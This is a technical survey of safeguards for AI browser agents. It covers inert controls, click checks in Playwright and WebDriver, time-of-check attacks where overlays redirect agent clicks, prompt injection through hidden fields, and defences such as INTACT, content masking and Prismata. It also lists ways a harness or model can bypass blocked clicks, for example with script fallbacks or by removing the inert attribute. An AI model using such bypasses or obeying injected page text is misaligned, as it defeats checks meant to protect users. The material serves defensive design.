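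The dialog limits only mouse and keyboard actions. A mouse click is subject to that limit only if the harness sends it through the browser's debugging interface or the operating system. If a script creates mouse events and fires them at the button, the browser does no hit testing, meaning it doesn't check which element is under the pointer. Cypress, a tool for testing websites, works roughly this way. According to Cypress' *Interacting with Elements*, the tool runs its own checks on the element and then fires the events a browser would fire. A harness built on such a tool depends entirely on the tool's checks, which developers can bypass.

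A key press goes to whichever element has focus. If a harness tries to focus the inert "Place order" button and then presses Enter, the focus doesn't move, and the key press may activate "Accept all cookies" in the dialog instead. Checking which element has focus before pressing Enter prevents this too.

When code sets a field's value, the browser fires no typing events, so if a site keeps its own copy of the form, that copy may not update.

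A script can submit a form with `requestSubmit()`, which checks required fields and fires the event that lets the site's scripts stop the order, or with `submit()`, which skips both. Neither method tests whether the button is inert, and `submit()` doesn't involve the button, so removing "Place order" from the snapshot would not block it. A harness has to restrict all three code routes, because any one of them can get past the dialog.

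### Playwright's checks

Playwright clicks with browser-level mouse input, but it first runs checks of its own. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists four for a click:

- **Visible:** the element has a box that isn't empty, and its style isn't `visibility: hidden`.
- **Stable:** the box has stayed the same for at least two animation frames in a row.
- **Receives events:** a hit test at the click point finds this element and not, for example, an overlay.
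- **Enabled:** the element isn't a form control with the `disabled` property.

Playwright waits for all four to pass and returns an error if they don't within the time limit.

An element at zero opacity counts as visible under this definition because it has a box. The documentation doesn't explain this choice, but the choice matches how browsers deliver clicks, and it lets Playwright use the transparent checkboxes that designers lay over custom-drawn ones. However, the shop's invisible "Delivery notes" field also passes all four checks, so a harness needs a separate opacity test to avoid fields the user can't see.

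Playwright's "enabled" check, as documented, ignores inertness. A click on the inert "Place order" button still fails, because the hit test finds another element. But for `fill()`, which enters text in a field, the documentation lists only checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable. With no hit test, Playwright could, by those rules, fill in an inert address field. Version 1.65 made clicking and typing wait for inertness to end, so this gap mainly affects harnesses on older versions. The documentation lists no checks for `press()`, `focus()` or `dispatchEvent()`, so developers should test these separately.

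Waiting can also change what the harness clicks. Playwright's documentation gives the example of a disabled "Sign Up" button that a site replaces with an enabled one after checking the user's name. If the harness searches for the button by name, Playwright waits and then clicks the replacement. This suits a test script, but an agent may press a button that wasn't there when the model read the page.

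Developers can use the `force` option to skip some of the checks, including the hit test. Playwright still sends a mouse click, so the browser does its own hit testing. A forced click on the inert "Place order" button therefore lands on whatever the browser finds at that point instead of placing the order, but the harness may record it as a success. `dispatchEvent()` is more dangerous because it fires the click event directly at the button.

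### WebDriver's two refusals

W3C's *WebDriver* (2018) defines a standard interface that many other tools, including Selenium, use to control browsers. The interface has two errors for a click that can't reach its target. "Element not interactable" means roughly that the driver (the program that passes commands to the browser) can't bring the element into view. "Element click intercepted" means that another element would receive the click.

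*WebDriver* (Garcia Campos, 2018) lists shared tests whose names indicate that an element out of view is not interactable, and that clicking one with `pointer-events: none` gives a "click intercepted" error.

Clicking an inert button will probably produce a "not interactable" error, at least in Firefox. Firefox's driver uses hit testing to list the elements at a point, and it returns this error if the target isn't in the list. In Mozilla's *"WebDriver:ElementClick" fails for SVG &lt;g&gt; elements*, the missing target was a group of shapes in a drawing, and the driver returned a message that it could not scroll the group into view. An agent that received this message for the inert "Place order" button might keep scrolling when it should be answering the cookie dialog. A harness can prevent this by checking for an open dialog and mentioning it in the error message.

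Some drivers used to lack this check. The old Firefox driver sent the click to the requested element even when another element covered it. A comment at Mozilla points out that no user could have done this. Chrome's driver returned an error in that case. When a developer added the check to the Firefox driver, he also added a setting to restore the old behaviour, because existing tests relied on it. Agent developers face similar pressure whenever a new check stops a task that used to work.

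### When the real control is under its label

A hit test can also block clicks on a control that everyone can use. *Enable Playwright to Click Accessible, Re-styled checkboxes and radios*, by ITenthusiasm, describes a common design in which the site shrinks the real checkbox to one pixel, clips it out of sight and draws a larger box as part of the label. Clicking the label ticks the checkbox, which also works with the keyboard and screen readers. But when a test finds the checkbox by name and tries to click it, Playwright blocks the click because the label "intercepts pointer events".

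Suppose the shop uses this design for "I accept the terms". The snapshot lists the checkbox, the model chooses it, and the harness returns an error that looks much like the one for a button behind a dialog. ITenthusiasm lists three workarounds, with different consequences for an agent:

- **Clicking the label** keeps the hit test, so an open dialog still blocks it. Searching the page for the label's text may find the wrong element, but the browser can list the labels that belong to a given checkbox.
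- **Focusing the checkbox and pressing Space** also respects inertness, if the harness confirms that the focus moved. It can reach a checkbox that the site has removed from the Tab order, however.
- **Calling the click method in a script** ticks the box even when it is inert.

ITenthusiasm wanted Playwright to try clicking the label automatically, with the same checks it would run on the checkbox, and possibly to ignore labels whose text doesn't match the requested name. A harness can do this itself. The exception is narrow because the browser already connects the label to the checkbox, and the harness would still refuse the click if an unrelated overlay were in the way.

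### Withholding the script fallback

Testers often respond to a refused click by running a script. Virtuoso QA, which sells testing software, includes JavaScript among the traditional solutions to "not interactable" errors. Models have probably learned to do the same from their training data.

For an agent, this fallback bypasses the check. If the harness blocks a click on the inert "Place order" button but the model also has a tool for running code in the page, the model can press the button with one line of script. It might do this simply to finish the task, even if it has no bad intentions and hasn't read a planted instruction.

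Removing the tool that lets the model run scripts in the page is a stronger safeguard than telling the model not to use it. A harness can offer a fixed set of actions, such as clicking, typing, selecting and scrolling, and perform each one through browser-level input. It shouldn't accept `force` as a parameter or offer `dispatchEvent()`. It should also block `javascript:` addresses, which run code in the page. If the agent also has a command line, the developer has to prevent the agent from using it to connect to the browser's debugging interface, because the model could send the same scripts that way.

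This restriction is harder to add to agents that normally act by writing code. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists writing code as one of three ways agents control a browser. Developers of these agents could allow code that only reads the page, but it is hard to tell from a script whether it will change anything. Running the script on a saved copy of the page would be safer.

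A developer may also have added the fallback to the harness's own code to make a difficult site work. A source-code checker can catch some of these cases. Biome's *noPlaywrightForceOption (JavaScript)* describes a rule that flags every use of Playwright's `force` option, but developers have to turn the rule on, and by default it only gives a warning. AgentQL's *How to solve Playwright timeout errors when interacting with elements*, written for users of a tool that helps agents find page elements, also advises against turning off Playwright's checks in most cases.

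Some sites will still have controls that work only through a script. The harness can prompt the user about each one, or the developer can write an exception for that control on that site. Either way, the user or the developer, not the model, decides when to skip the check.

### The time between reading and clicking

Even a real mouse click can go wrong if the page changes after the harness has captured it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Jiang and colleagues define it for browser agents by comparing the page when the agent reads it (*c*) with the page when the agent acts (*u*). If *s* is the state of the page and Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in that state, the agent is vulnerable when

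*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>)

A page change does no harm if it happens away from the spot the agent is about to click. In an example from the Forbes homepage, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent has decided to click, so the agent opens the advertisement. A person would usually notice the change and wait, but the agent is still acting on its view of the page from before the advertisement loaded.

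Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a Linux desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. Over ten tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Faster models would shorten it, but a page can change in a few hundredths of a second.

### An overlay that appears after the screenshot

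Xu's study, published in April 2026, tested how an attacker could use those seconds. It assumes the attacker already runs code in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious application or browser extension. This is a large assumption, because such an attacker could often steal data or submit forms without waiting for an agent.

One attack used a checkout page with a "Place Order" button. The page also contained a transparent layer the size of the window, hidden with `display: none`. One second after the harness took its screenshot, the attack switched the layer on. The page looked the same, but the layer intercepted the agent's click and sent the form to the attacker's address. The attack worked in all 45 trials with Claude, every time with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus, and 91.1 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model.

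Another attack raised a hidden desktop window over the button. It caught all of Claude's clicks, 57.8 per cent of GPT-4o's and none of Qwen's. Qwen's clicks missed the window only because Xu had positioned it where Claude tends to click, and Qwen clicked slightly lower. A third attack opened new windows. One that filled the screen redirected 66.7 per cent of Claude's clicks, but a banner in the corner and a warning dialog in the centre redirected none.

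Xu's proposed defence takes a second screenshot just before the click. It compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the click point, then the rest of the screen, then the list of open windows. If any of these has changed too much, the harness cancels the click. The comparison takes less than a tenth of a second.

In the Claude trials, the defence stopped all 180 attacks that used desktop windows, but 90 of these used the banner or the warning dialog, which had redirected no clicks even without the defence. Against the transparent layer, it cancelled one click in 45, and only because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. The two screenshots were otherwise identical, so the defence had nothing to detect.

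Xu reports no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but ordinary websites would probably cause many. The defence cancels a click if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels outside the square change. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, that is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels, smaller than most advertisements. A harness for the open web would need a looser limit, and small overlays away from the click point could then go unnoticed.

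### What a page's own scripts can do

A page can run much the same attack without any access to the desktop. Its scripts can add a transparent layer and switch it on with a timer. The attacker doesn't know exactly when the harness read the page, but a rough guess will often be good enough when the model takes several seconds to respond. Any script that runs in the page itself can do this, but an advertiser confined to a frame can't cover the surrounding page.

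A site owner gains little by redirecting a click between the site's own buttons, because the owner already decides what each button does. The owner could gain more by moving a frame from another site under the click, such as a site where the user is logged in. Changing a price just before the click could also lead the agent to exceed the user's spending limit.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents against changes that a page can make by itself, using nine test pages they built and five real websites. On some pages, a new element replaced the target, such as a "Subscribe Now" button where "Continue Reading" had been. On others, the target stayed the same but the information on the page changed. For example, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding. The remaining pages used one-time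 passwords or puzzles that expired.

The seven agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed every test. One of them, Midscene, also read the page's structure, but this didn't help because it still clicked at a point. The three agents that clicked on a chosen element, including Browser Use, passed all five tests in which the layout changed. If the target was gone, the action usually failed instead of landing on something else. But all ten agents failed when a price changed or a password expired, because the button they meant to click was still there.

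The researchers' defence attaches two observers to the page while the model is deciding what to do. One records changes to elements, text and certain attributes, and the other records changes in size. If either has recorded a change when the agent is ready to act, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user. In the 14 tests on OpenAI's sample agent, each run ten times, this prevented every failure. A warning in the model's instructions had no measurable effect. The defence cut the time available for an attack from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

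These results may overstate how well the defence handles overlays. Jiang and colleagues expect the size observer to detect them because an overlay changes the boxes of the elements below. But a layer with a fixed position, like Xu's, doesn't move or resize anything below it. Their example attributes include `disabled` and `hidden` but not `style` or `inert`, so both observers might miss an existing layer being switched on through its style. Adding a hit test just before the click would help. The researchers also accept that harmless changes, such as refreshed advertisements, will cause unnecessary interruptions.

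### Chrome's check at the moment of the click

Chrome's built-in agent can compare the element the model saw with the one that would receive the click. Chromium 139, from August 2025, had no such comparison for clicks at a point. The copy in Debian's *click_tool.cc* checks only that the point is inside the window. A fuller check appears in Chromium (2025), and it works in these steps when the model picks a point:

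1. The browser looks up which element was at that point in the last page description it captured for the agent.
2. It cancels the click if a different, separately rendered frame now occupies the point.
3. The process that runs the page does a hit test at the point.
4. If the result is the element from the description, or something inside it, the click can go ahead. Otherwise the code returns an error saying that the element has changed or no longer exists.
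5. If the target is a form control with the `disabled` attribute, Chrome refuses the click. If not, it sends a mouse click.

When the model names an element by its number, Chrome picks a point on that element and checks whether anything covers that point. For a partly covered element, Chromium has code that looks for an uncovered spot.

This comparison would catch Xu's transparent layer, because the description has a button at that point and the hit test finds the layer. It should also stop a click on the inert "Place order" button. Chromium's click code has no separate test for inertness, but the hit test skips the button and returns something else. The agent would then receive an error about a changed or covered element, even if the button is neither. The code doesn't test for `aria-disabled` or `aria-hidden`, so those remain hints.

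The protection depends on the feature switch `kGlicActorToctouValidation`. With the switch off, the page's process logs a mismatch and lets the click proceed. Even with it on, Chromium allows a click if the page description has no record of the target, or if a numbered element has moved so far that the click point is outside its old box. Comments in the code show that the developers intend to turn these cases into errors. Chromium also accepts elements inside the target, so if the description has only a large container at the chosen point, a button that appears inside that container later will pass the check.

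Chrome's check also compares elements but not their labels. Many sites reuse a button element and change its label, so "Review order" can become "Place order" and still pass the check. A harness can reread the button's role and name just before the click and cancel if they differ from the snapshot. For a purchase, it should also reread the total and use code to compare it with the user's limit. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a model inspect the page afterwards as an extra safeguard, which can detect a mistake but can't undo an order.

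If a harness checks the target and clicks it in separate commands, the page can change in the short gap between them. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a condition, such as the target's identity and position being unchanged, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. This would protect against changes the browser can detect, but not against a shop that leaves the page alone and charges a different price on its server.

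## Limiting actions by who wrote the element and what it can do

Checking that a user could press a button doesn't establish who put it on the page. On the shop's checkout page, a visible button may belong to an advertiser, and a hidden form input may hold the shop's order number. A harness that relies on visibility alone would accept the advertiser's button and reject the shop's input. To tell them apart, it needs each element's provenance, the record of which party created or changed it.

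Browsers already separate parties by origin, the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, but an agent that reads and acts across several origins can undo this separation. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the flaws its researchers exploited in several agentic browsers to inadequate isolation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) studied seven such browsers at the University of Washington and carried out a full attack on ChatGPT Atlas that stole data from another site. They found that Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini also met the preconditions for this attack, assuming a successful prompt injection.

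### Chrome's restriction by origin

Google's plan for Chrome limits the agent to origins that matter to the user's task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists that the browser keeps for each session:

- **Read-only origins:** the model may receive their content.
- **Read-writable origins:** the agent may also click and type there.

The model doesn't see frames whose origin is on neither list. On the checkout page, a payment company's card form would be on the read-writable list, while an unrelated advertisement would be on neither, so its text couldn't influence the model.

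The model can propose new origins, but a separate gating function has to approve them. This function doesn't read web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an attacker could otherwise make the agent leak private data by putting it in an address.

The first release tracked only the read-writable list. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks, so some versions of Chrome may not follow the full design.

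The restriction also doesn't distinguish between elements in the same document, because they all share its origin. If an advertiser's script runs directly in the shop's page, any button it adds would count as the shop's own under Chrome's lists.

*ce llm ate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the agent's authority at the browser level, using a sandbox that applies rules to the requests the browser sends to a site. The sandbox could block a request to change a password, for example, whichever button triggered it. But it needs a map from each site's requests to their meanings, and Iqbal points out that websites don't provide one.

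### INTACT's record of each element

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, tracks provenance for each element and works with an unmodified Chromium browser. It builds a version of the page called GENTREE, which combines the DOM of every frame, the accessibility tree and a log of what each script has done. Each element gets a record containing:

- its tag, attributes, text and parent;
- the document it is in, and whether that document belongs to the visited site or a third party;
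- its accessibility role and name, if it has them;
- the script that created it, and any parties that changed its text, attributes or event listeners (code that responds to clicks and other events);
- what an agent can do with it, and what might happen as a result.

GENTREE keeps hidden inputs, scripts and hidden sections of the page because their content can still reach an agent. It therefore doesn't depend on a visibility filter to catch everything dangerous.

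INTACT finds out who wrote an element by running a script in every frame before the page's own scripts start. This script wraps the browser functions that create, insert and change elements. Whenever a page script calls one of them, INTACT identifies that script by reading the call stack, the list of functions running at that moment. Some scripts generate more code while they run, which would normally hide where the new code came from, so INTACT gives that code an artificial address that can be traced to the script that generated it.

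If INTACT can't identify the script behind a change, it treats the element as untrusted. This happened with 1.58 per cent of the elements that scripts created or changed in Iqbal's crawl of real pages. INTACT attributed every element correctly in 24 test cases with known authors.

### Rules for what an element can do

INTACT has ten labels for interactions, such as clicking, typing and uploading, and thirteen for effects, such as opening a page, sending a request and changing the DOM. It assigns them with 76 rules based on an element's tag and attributes. Another 14 rules adjust the labels based on the surrounding elements and the element's ARIA attributes and computed style. For example, text inside a link inherits the link's click label, and a disabled button loses all its interaction labels.

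Some components have custom tags whose behaviour depends on the site's scripts. INTACT lets the model read these components but allows no interactions with them unless their ARIA role declares one. This is cautious, but it may make some working controls unusable.

The rules also classify effects by whether anyone can undo them. INTACT can reverse a local change, such as a changed menu selection, but it can't recall a request once the browser has sent it. Typing into a third party's frame counts as sending data out, because the third party can read the field immediately.

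Under these rules, the main "Place order" button may still count as clickable while the shop's cookie dialog makes it inert, so the harness should also send clicks as browser-level input.

### Planning one element at a time

An attacker usually needs the agent to act on something else, such as the site's payment button, because the attacker's own text can't press anything. INTACT makes this difficult by keeping each element's text out of decisions about other elements:

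1. The harness splits the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters and asks the model, in a separate call for each, whether the task needs anything there.
2. If several chunks qualify, another call picks the best one.
3. The harness goes through that chunk one element at a time. For each, the model sees the user's request, the element's own markup, a log of the actions chosen so far and a note on whether the element is in a form.
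4. The model decides whether to click, type into or select that element, or to leave it alone.
5. The harness checks that the element allows the action. If a third party created or changed the element, the harness also asks the user for permission.

Suppose the user wants paper towels from Sam's Club, and the next element the model considers is a button labelled "Search". The log records that the agent typed into a field two elements earlier in the same form, so the model can infer, without seeing that field's text, that it should press the button.

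The model never sees or chooses element identifiers during this process. Ordinary code attaches each decision to the element in that call, so the model can't name another button even if an instruction tells it to click one. The model does read many elements together when choosing a chunk, and an attacker could use this to draw it to the wrong part of the page. That might make the task fail, but it couldn't make the agent click another element.

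Iqbal demonstrates this limit on a payment page he built. The payment company's frame contains a field, hidden off-screen, with placeholder text requesting the names of the items in the cart. The browser's same-origin policy stops the frame from reading the cart. A conventional agent that read the whole page typed the names into the hidden field. INTACT couldn't, because the model didn't have the cart's text when it processed that field. The harness also held back the legitimate card details until the user agreed to send them.

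### The "Buy Now" button

Iqbal's crawl found a button labelled "Buy Now" in a website's main document. An advertiser's script had put it there.

| Part of the record | What INTACT found |
|---|---|
| Element | a button with the text "Buy Now" |
| Document | the visited site's own |
| Accessibility tree | a button named "Buy Now" |
| Provenance | an advertiser's script created it and set its text |
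| Interactions | click, focus, hover, open a pop-up |
| Effects | open a page, load a page in a frame, send a request |

The effects come from an advertising link around the button. Chrome would treat the button as part of the site if it checked only the origin. The accessibility tree doesn't show who wrote the button, and a visibility check would not reject it.

If the user asks an agent to buy the product on this page, INTACT's model may choose the "Buy Now" button, because it receives only the button's markup and the label fits the task. The harness then finds that the element allows a click but that the advertiser's script created it, so it asks the user before clicking. INTACT doesn't have to recognise the button as an advertisement or judge whether the advertiser is honest.

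The same click would be correct if the user had asked to open the advertisement. The harness can't tell from provenance whether the user wanted the click, so INTACT prompts for consent instead of blocking every third-party element. Many useful elements, such as calendars, video players and card forms, can come from third parties.

### How often browsers miss the author

To test attribution, Iqbal sampled 1,386 popular websites across fifteen categories in September 2026 and captured 1,270 home pages. The browser's usual method attributes an element to a third party only if the element is in a third party's frame or loads something from a third party. On the average page, this method attributed 10 per cent of elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7 per cent.

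Across all the pages, the browser's method missed 58.7 per cent of the third-party elements INTACT found. It missed a larger share of the riskier ones, including 90.3 per cent of those that accept text and 92.2 per cent of those that submit forms. The missed text fields appeared on 41.4 per cent of pages.

Third parties may not have written all of the missed content in these figures, because INTACT also counts a site's own element as third-party if an outside script changes its text or attributes, or adds an event listener. If the shop uses another company's analytics script to record clicks on "Place order", INTACT could ask for consent before pressing the shop's own button. This may be reasonable, since the script could change what the click does, but it will sometimes interrupt the user unnecessarily.

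### Attacks and lost functions

Iqbal then put one attack on each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to follow any instructions it found, even if they conflicted with the user's request. This tests what happens once the model is following an attacker's instructions, so the results don't depend on how well a particular model resists them.

A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks, and the agent would have carried out those actions. Only 12.8 per cent got through INTACT's planner, and the harness would have asked the user before acting on any of them. The two percentages therefore measure different levels of harm.

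INTACT was much better against text that told the agent to click something else. Only 8 of 545 such attacks led the model to propose a click, and each time it chose the attacker's own text. The harness would have rejected those clicks because plain text has no click action. Other attacks added their own controls to get the agent to copy data from elsewhere on the page, and 132 of 546 got through. In 101 of those 132, the model chose only to click a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. The conventional planner copied the data in 345 cases and INTACT in none.

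The isolation also removes information that some tasks need. INTACT can't compare values in different elements, so a user who asked for the cheapest of three kettles might not get it. Iqbal used a language model to judge both planners' choices on harmless versions of the pages. On 3.7 per cent of tasks, only the conventional planner's choice was judged suitable.

This probably understates the disruption. The judge, which was the same model as the planners, gave uncertain verdicts on around a third of each planner's plans, and nobody ran the plans to see whether the tasks succeeded. On 34 per cent of tasks, INTACT's plan lacked at least one step that the conventional plan included, although some of the missing steps only answered cookie dialogs.

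INTACT was also slow. The median plan took 83.2 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, and cost about twice as much at $0.0045. Iqbal estimates that running more model calls in parallel would reduce the median to 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

### Hiding untrusted regions behind placeholders

INTACT lets the model read third-party text one element at a time. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps such text away from the model that controls the agent. The site's owner labels the regions that hold untrusted content, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. The system replaces each region with a placeholder with an identifier, so the agent can detect that a review is there but can't read it.

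Many tasks don't need the hidden text. If one does, the agent can ask a separate "quarantined" model about a particular region. It has to specify the type of answer it wants:

- yes or no;
- a whole number or decimal within a given range;
- a date;
- one choice from a list of up to ten.

The quarantined model reads the region and replies, and ordinary code checks that the reply has the right type. For example, the agent could ask whether a review mentions a broken handle and receive "yes". If the review also contained an instruction to visit another site, a yes-or-no reply couldn't include it.

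Some questions need a free-text answer, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. For these, the user sees the agent's question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on ten websites they built and on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. On the ten websites, the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On GitLab, they could no longer complete a few tasks that needed free text until users were allowed to approve the text. Median costs on the ten websites rose by 5 to 84 per cent.

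Typed answers stop instructions from reaching the agent, but an attacker can still cause a wrong answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks the quarantined model about each one, "Is this project name dotfiles?" If an attacker tricks the model into answering yes for the attacker's project, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering.

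The method mainly limits what the agent can read. The agent can still click a placeholder that stands for a link or button, so a developer who wants to stop it from clicking an advertisement has to add a rule for that.

### When a masking label is wrong

The guarantee depends on the owner labelling everything that needs it. To test the effect of a labelling error, Nikolić and colleagues left one GitLab region unmasked, the issue description that contained their attacks. The attack success rate rose from zero to 6 per cent, compared with 17 per cent with no defence and 8 per cent with only a warning in the agent's instructions.

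There were 12 attack goals and the margins of error were wide, so the difference between 6 and 8 per cent means little. One missing label removed the guarantee and left the agent dependent on the model's caution, as it would be with a warning alone.

Owners can probably label comments and reviews easily. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors (patterns that match groups of elements) for each of three large sites. Content from third-party scripts is harder to label, as Iqbal notes, because the scripts add elements while the page runs and the owner may not know what they will add. The shop could label the box reserved for an advertisement, but the advertiser's script could add a button outside that box.

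For sites without labels, Nikolić and colleagues had a language model infer them from the page's structure. They removed the text first so that an attacker couldn't use it to influence the labels. They then compared the model's labels with people's. Of the groups of elements that either the model or people had marked as untrusted, the model missed 5.8 per cent on Booking.com, 8.5 per cent on GitLab and none on Reddit. These rates are good for a filter, but one missed region was enough to break the guarantee in the earlier test.

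### Prismata's inferred authors

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) also uses a model to infer who wrote each part of a page, but limits the effect of a wrong label. The four possible labels are the site's developers, its users, businesses that sell or publish through it, and outside parties such as advertisers.

The model starts at the top of the DOM and labels each element before reading its contents. If it reaches a container with the heading "Customer reviews", it can label everything inside as user content without reading a single review. An element can't receive more trust than the one that contains it. The system removes untrusted content the task doesn't need and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only by taking away the identifiers the agent would use to act on it.

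Prismata also checks each control against the user's task. For this check, called the action gate, the model sees only the control and the chain of elements that contain it. Suppose a review tells the agent to reset the user's password. The review isn't in the chain above the account settings button, so it can't influence the decision to block that button during a shopping task. The control ends up with the stricter of the two results. If cap(*e*, *t*) is what the agent may do with element *e* during task *t*, then

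cap(*e*, *t*) = min(cap<sub>gate</sub>(*e*, *t*), cap<sub>author</sub>(*e*, *t*))

Ordinary code enforces this limit again when the agent tries to act.

The design is vulnerable if an attacker's text lies in the chain above a control and nothing earlier shows that the text is untrusted. Villa and Tan looked for such cases among 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real pages. Only 1,086 (1.2 per cent) contained a control, and 94 of those (0.10 per cent of the total) had nothing earlier to show the text was untrusted. Excluding links, which should be harmless on sites where following a link never changes anything, leaves 15 cases (0.017 per cent).

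These rates are encouraging but may understate the risk. The 94 cases are 8.7 per cent of the content that contained a control, and an attacker could seek out sites where such cases occur. Language models also labelled the content for this count, so some of their mistakes will have affected it.

### When Prismata's label is wrong

Prismata's two checks give it some protection against labelling errors. If the model mistakes a review section for the developers' own content, the agent may read an injected instruction there. But the action gate can still block the password button, because that decision doesn't involve the review. The opposite mistake makes the agent less useful. If the model labels the shop's main section as user content, every control inside it loses privileges, perhaps including "Place order".

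Villa and Tan compared six models with a human expert on 20 pages. The expert would also have allowed more than 93 per cent of the elements that each model allowed. Villa and Tan acknowledge that one mistake on an important element could still let an attack through.

In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. With no attack, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent, or by about one-ninth. Pop-ups are a narrow test, and although Villa and Tan also tried a benchmark of attacks on GitLab and a forum, the undefended agent already resisted nearly all of those, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence works.

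### The same content under each method

The table shows how the methods would treat three items on the shop's pages. It assumes that Chrome uses its full design and that the shop has labelled its review section for Untrusted Content Masking.

| Method | Ad in a frame from another site | Button an ad script adds to the shop's page | Customer review that the shop's server sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin lists | hidden from the model | treated as the shop's | treated as the shop's |
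| INTACT | user must agree to any action | user must agree to any action | treated as the shop's, but can't affect decisions on other elements |
| Untrusted Content Masking | hidden if labelled | hidden only if a label covers it | hidden |
| Prismata | removed or read-only, if the model identifies it | depends on clues in the page | removed or read-only, if the model identifies it |

INTACT is best at catching the script's button because it detects the script creating the button. Prismata could miss a button that imitates the shop's own design, and the action gate might allow it because "Buy Now" fits a shopping task. INTACT is weaker with reviews because it treats whatever the shop's server sends as the shop's own content, even if a customer wrote it. If a review contained a malicious link, INTACT could click it without asking the user.

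A harness could combine the methods by recording which scripts write to the page and labelling the sections that hold users' content. If either method marks an element as untrusted, the harness could require consent before acting on it, or refuse to act.

### What the guarantees assume

INTACT, Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata all assume that the visited site is honest. In a test that Iqbal cites, researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet entered the user's saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. A fake shop writes its own buttons and can label them as it likes, so correctly identifying who wrote a button wouldn't reveal the fraud. Chrome has a separate rule that could help, because its agent is supposed to pause before any purchase, whoever wrote the button.

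INTACT identifies a script's owner by the domain that serves it, so it can attribute a third party's deceptive content to an honest site. If the shop copies a contaminated library onto its own server, everything the library writes will appear to come from the shop. The same happens if the shop's own script fetches a supplier's product descriptions and adds them to the page. Iqbal suggests marking a script as untrusted once it receives data from a third party, but INTACT doesn't do this yet.

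INTACT's records are also reliable only if the page's scripts don't alter or evade its monitoring script. They could do either, because the monitoring script has to run alongside them to observe their calls. A harness can run scripts that only inspect the page in an isolated world, but the monitoring script couldn't intercept the page's calls from there. Iqbal proposes moving the monitoring into the browser, where page scripts couldn't reach it, but a harness would then need a modified browser.

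INTACT doesn't yet monitor shadow roots, which hold parts of a page that a component keeps separate from the main DOM tree, such as chat boxes and media players. INTACT attributes elements without a record to the document that contains them, so it could wrongly attribute a third party's button in a shadow root to the site itself. Until INTACT monitors shadow roots, a harness could treat everything inside them as untrusted. It would need to do the same for content added by browser extensions, which INTACT doesn't monitor either.

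### Whether users will read the prompts

INTACT stops the remaining 12.8 per cent of attacks only if users refuse to approve them, and Iqbal's experiment didn't include any users. People who have to approve many harmless actions are likely to stop reading the prompts.

INTACT would have asked for consent on 112 of Iqbal's 1,091 harmless tasks, about one in ten. In 58 of these, the agent was only answering a cookie dialog run by another company. In another 22, the "third party" was the site itself using a second domain, such as the one where Sam's Club keeps its images. If developers made exceptions for these two groups, only 32 tasks would still require consent. But each exception also means trusting everything the exempted domain adds to the page.

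A prompt worded "Allow the agent to click Buy Now?" would mislead someone who wants to buy the product, because the advertiser chose the button's label. The harness could instead use its record to write, "An advertiser added this button. Pressing it opens another page and sends a request. Continue?" For typing, the prompt could show the exact text and the company that would receive it.

Even a careful user can't always tell whether the answer is correct. Suppose an agent using Untrusted Content Masking asks for a seller's email address, and the seller's page contains a false one. The user sees the question, the page's text and a matching answer. Nothing in the prompt shows that the address is wrong, so the user would need to check it somewhere else.

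## What a website can enforce against a visiting agent

The limits described so far all run in the visitor's browser or harness. A site owner controls neither and can't find out whether a visiting agent respects inert buttons or asks its user before acting. But the owner controls the server, which receives a request whenever someone tries to buy, post or delete something and can refuse the request.

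### An inert "Delete account" button

Suppose the example shop doesn't want customers to close their accounts while a parcel is on its way. Its developer makes the "Delete account" section of the settings page inert until the parcel arrives. Nothing happens when customers click the button, so the restriction appears to work.

When the button is active, clicking it makes the page's script send a request to an address such as `/account/delete`. The browser attaches the customer's login cookie, and the script adds the token that proves the request came from one of the shop's own pages. The server checks the cookie and the token, then deletes the account.

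An agent can cause the same request while the button is inert. Its harness could:

- call the button's click method, which ignores inertness;
- remove the `inert` attribute and then click normally;
- find the address in the page's script and send the request from the page;
- copy the cookie and token into a command-line tool and send the request from there.

The server receives a valid cookie and a valid token each time. Nothing in the request shows whether the button was inert, so the server deletes the account. The token doesn't prevent this because it guards against forged requests from other sites, and this agent is working inside the shop's own page.

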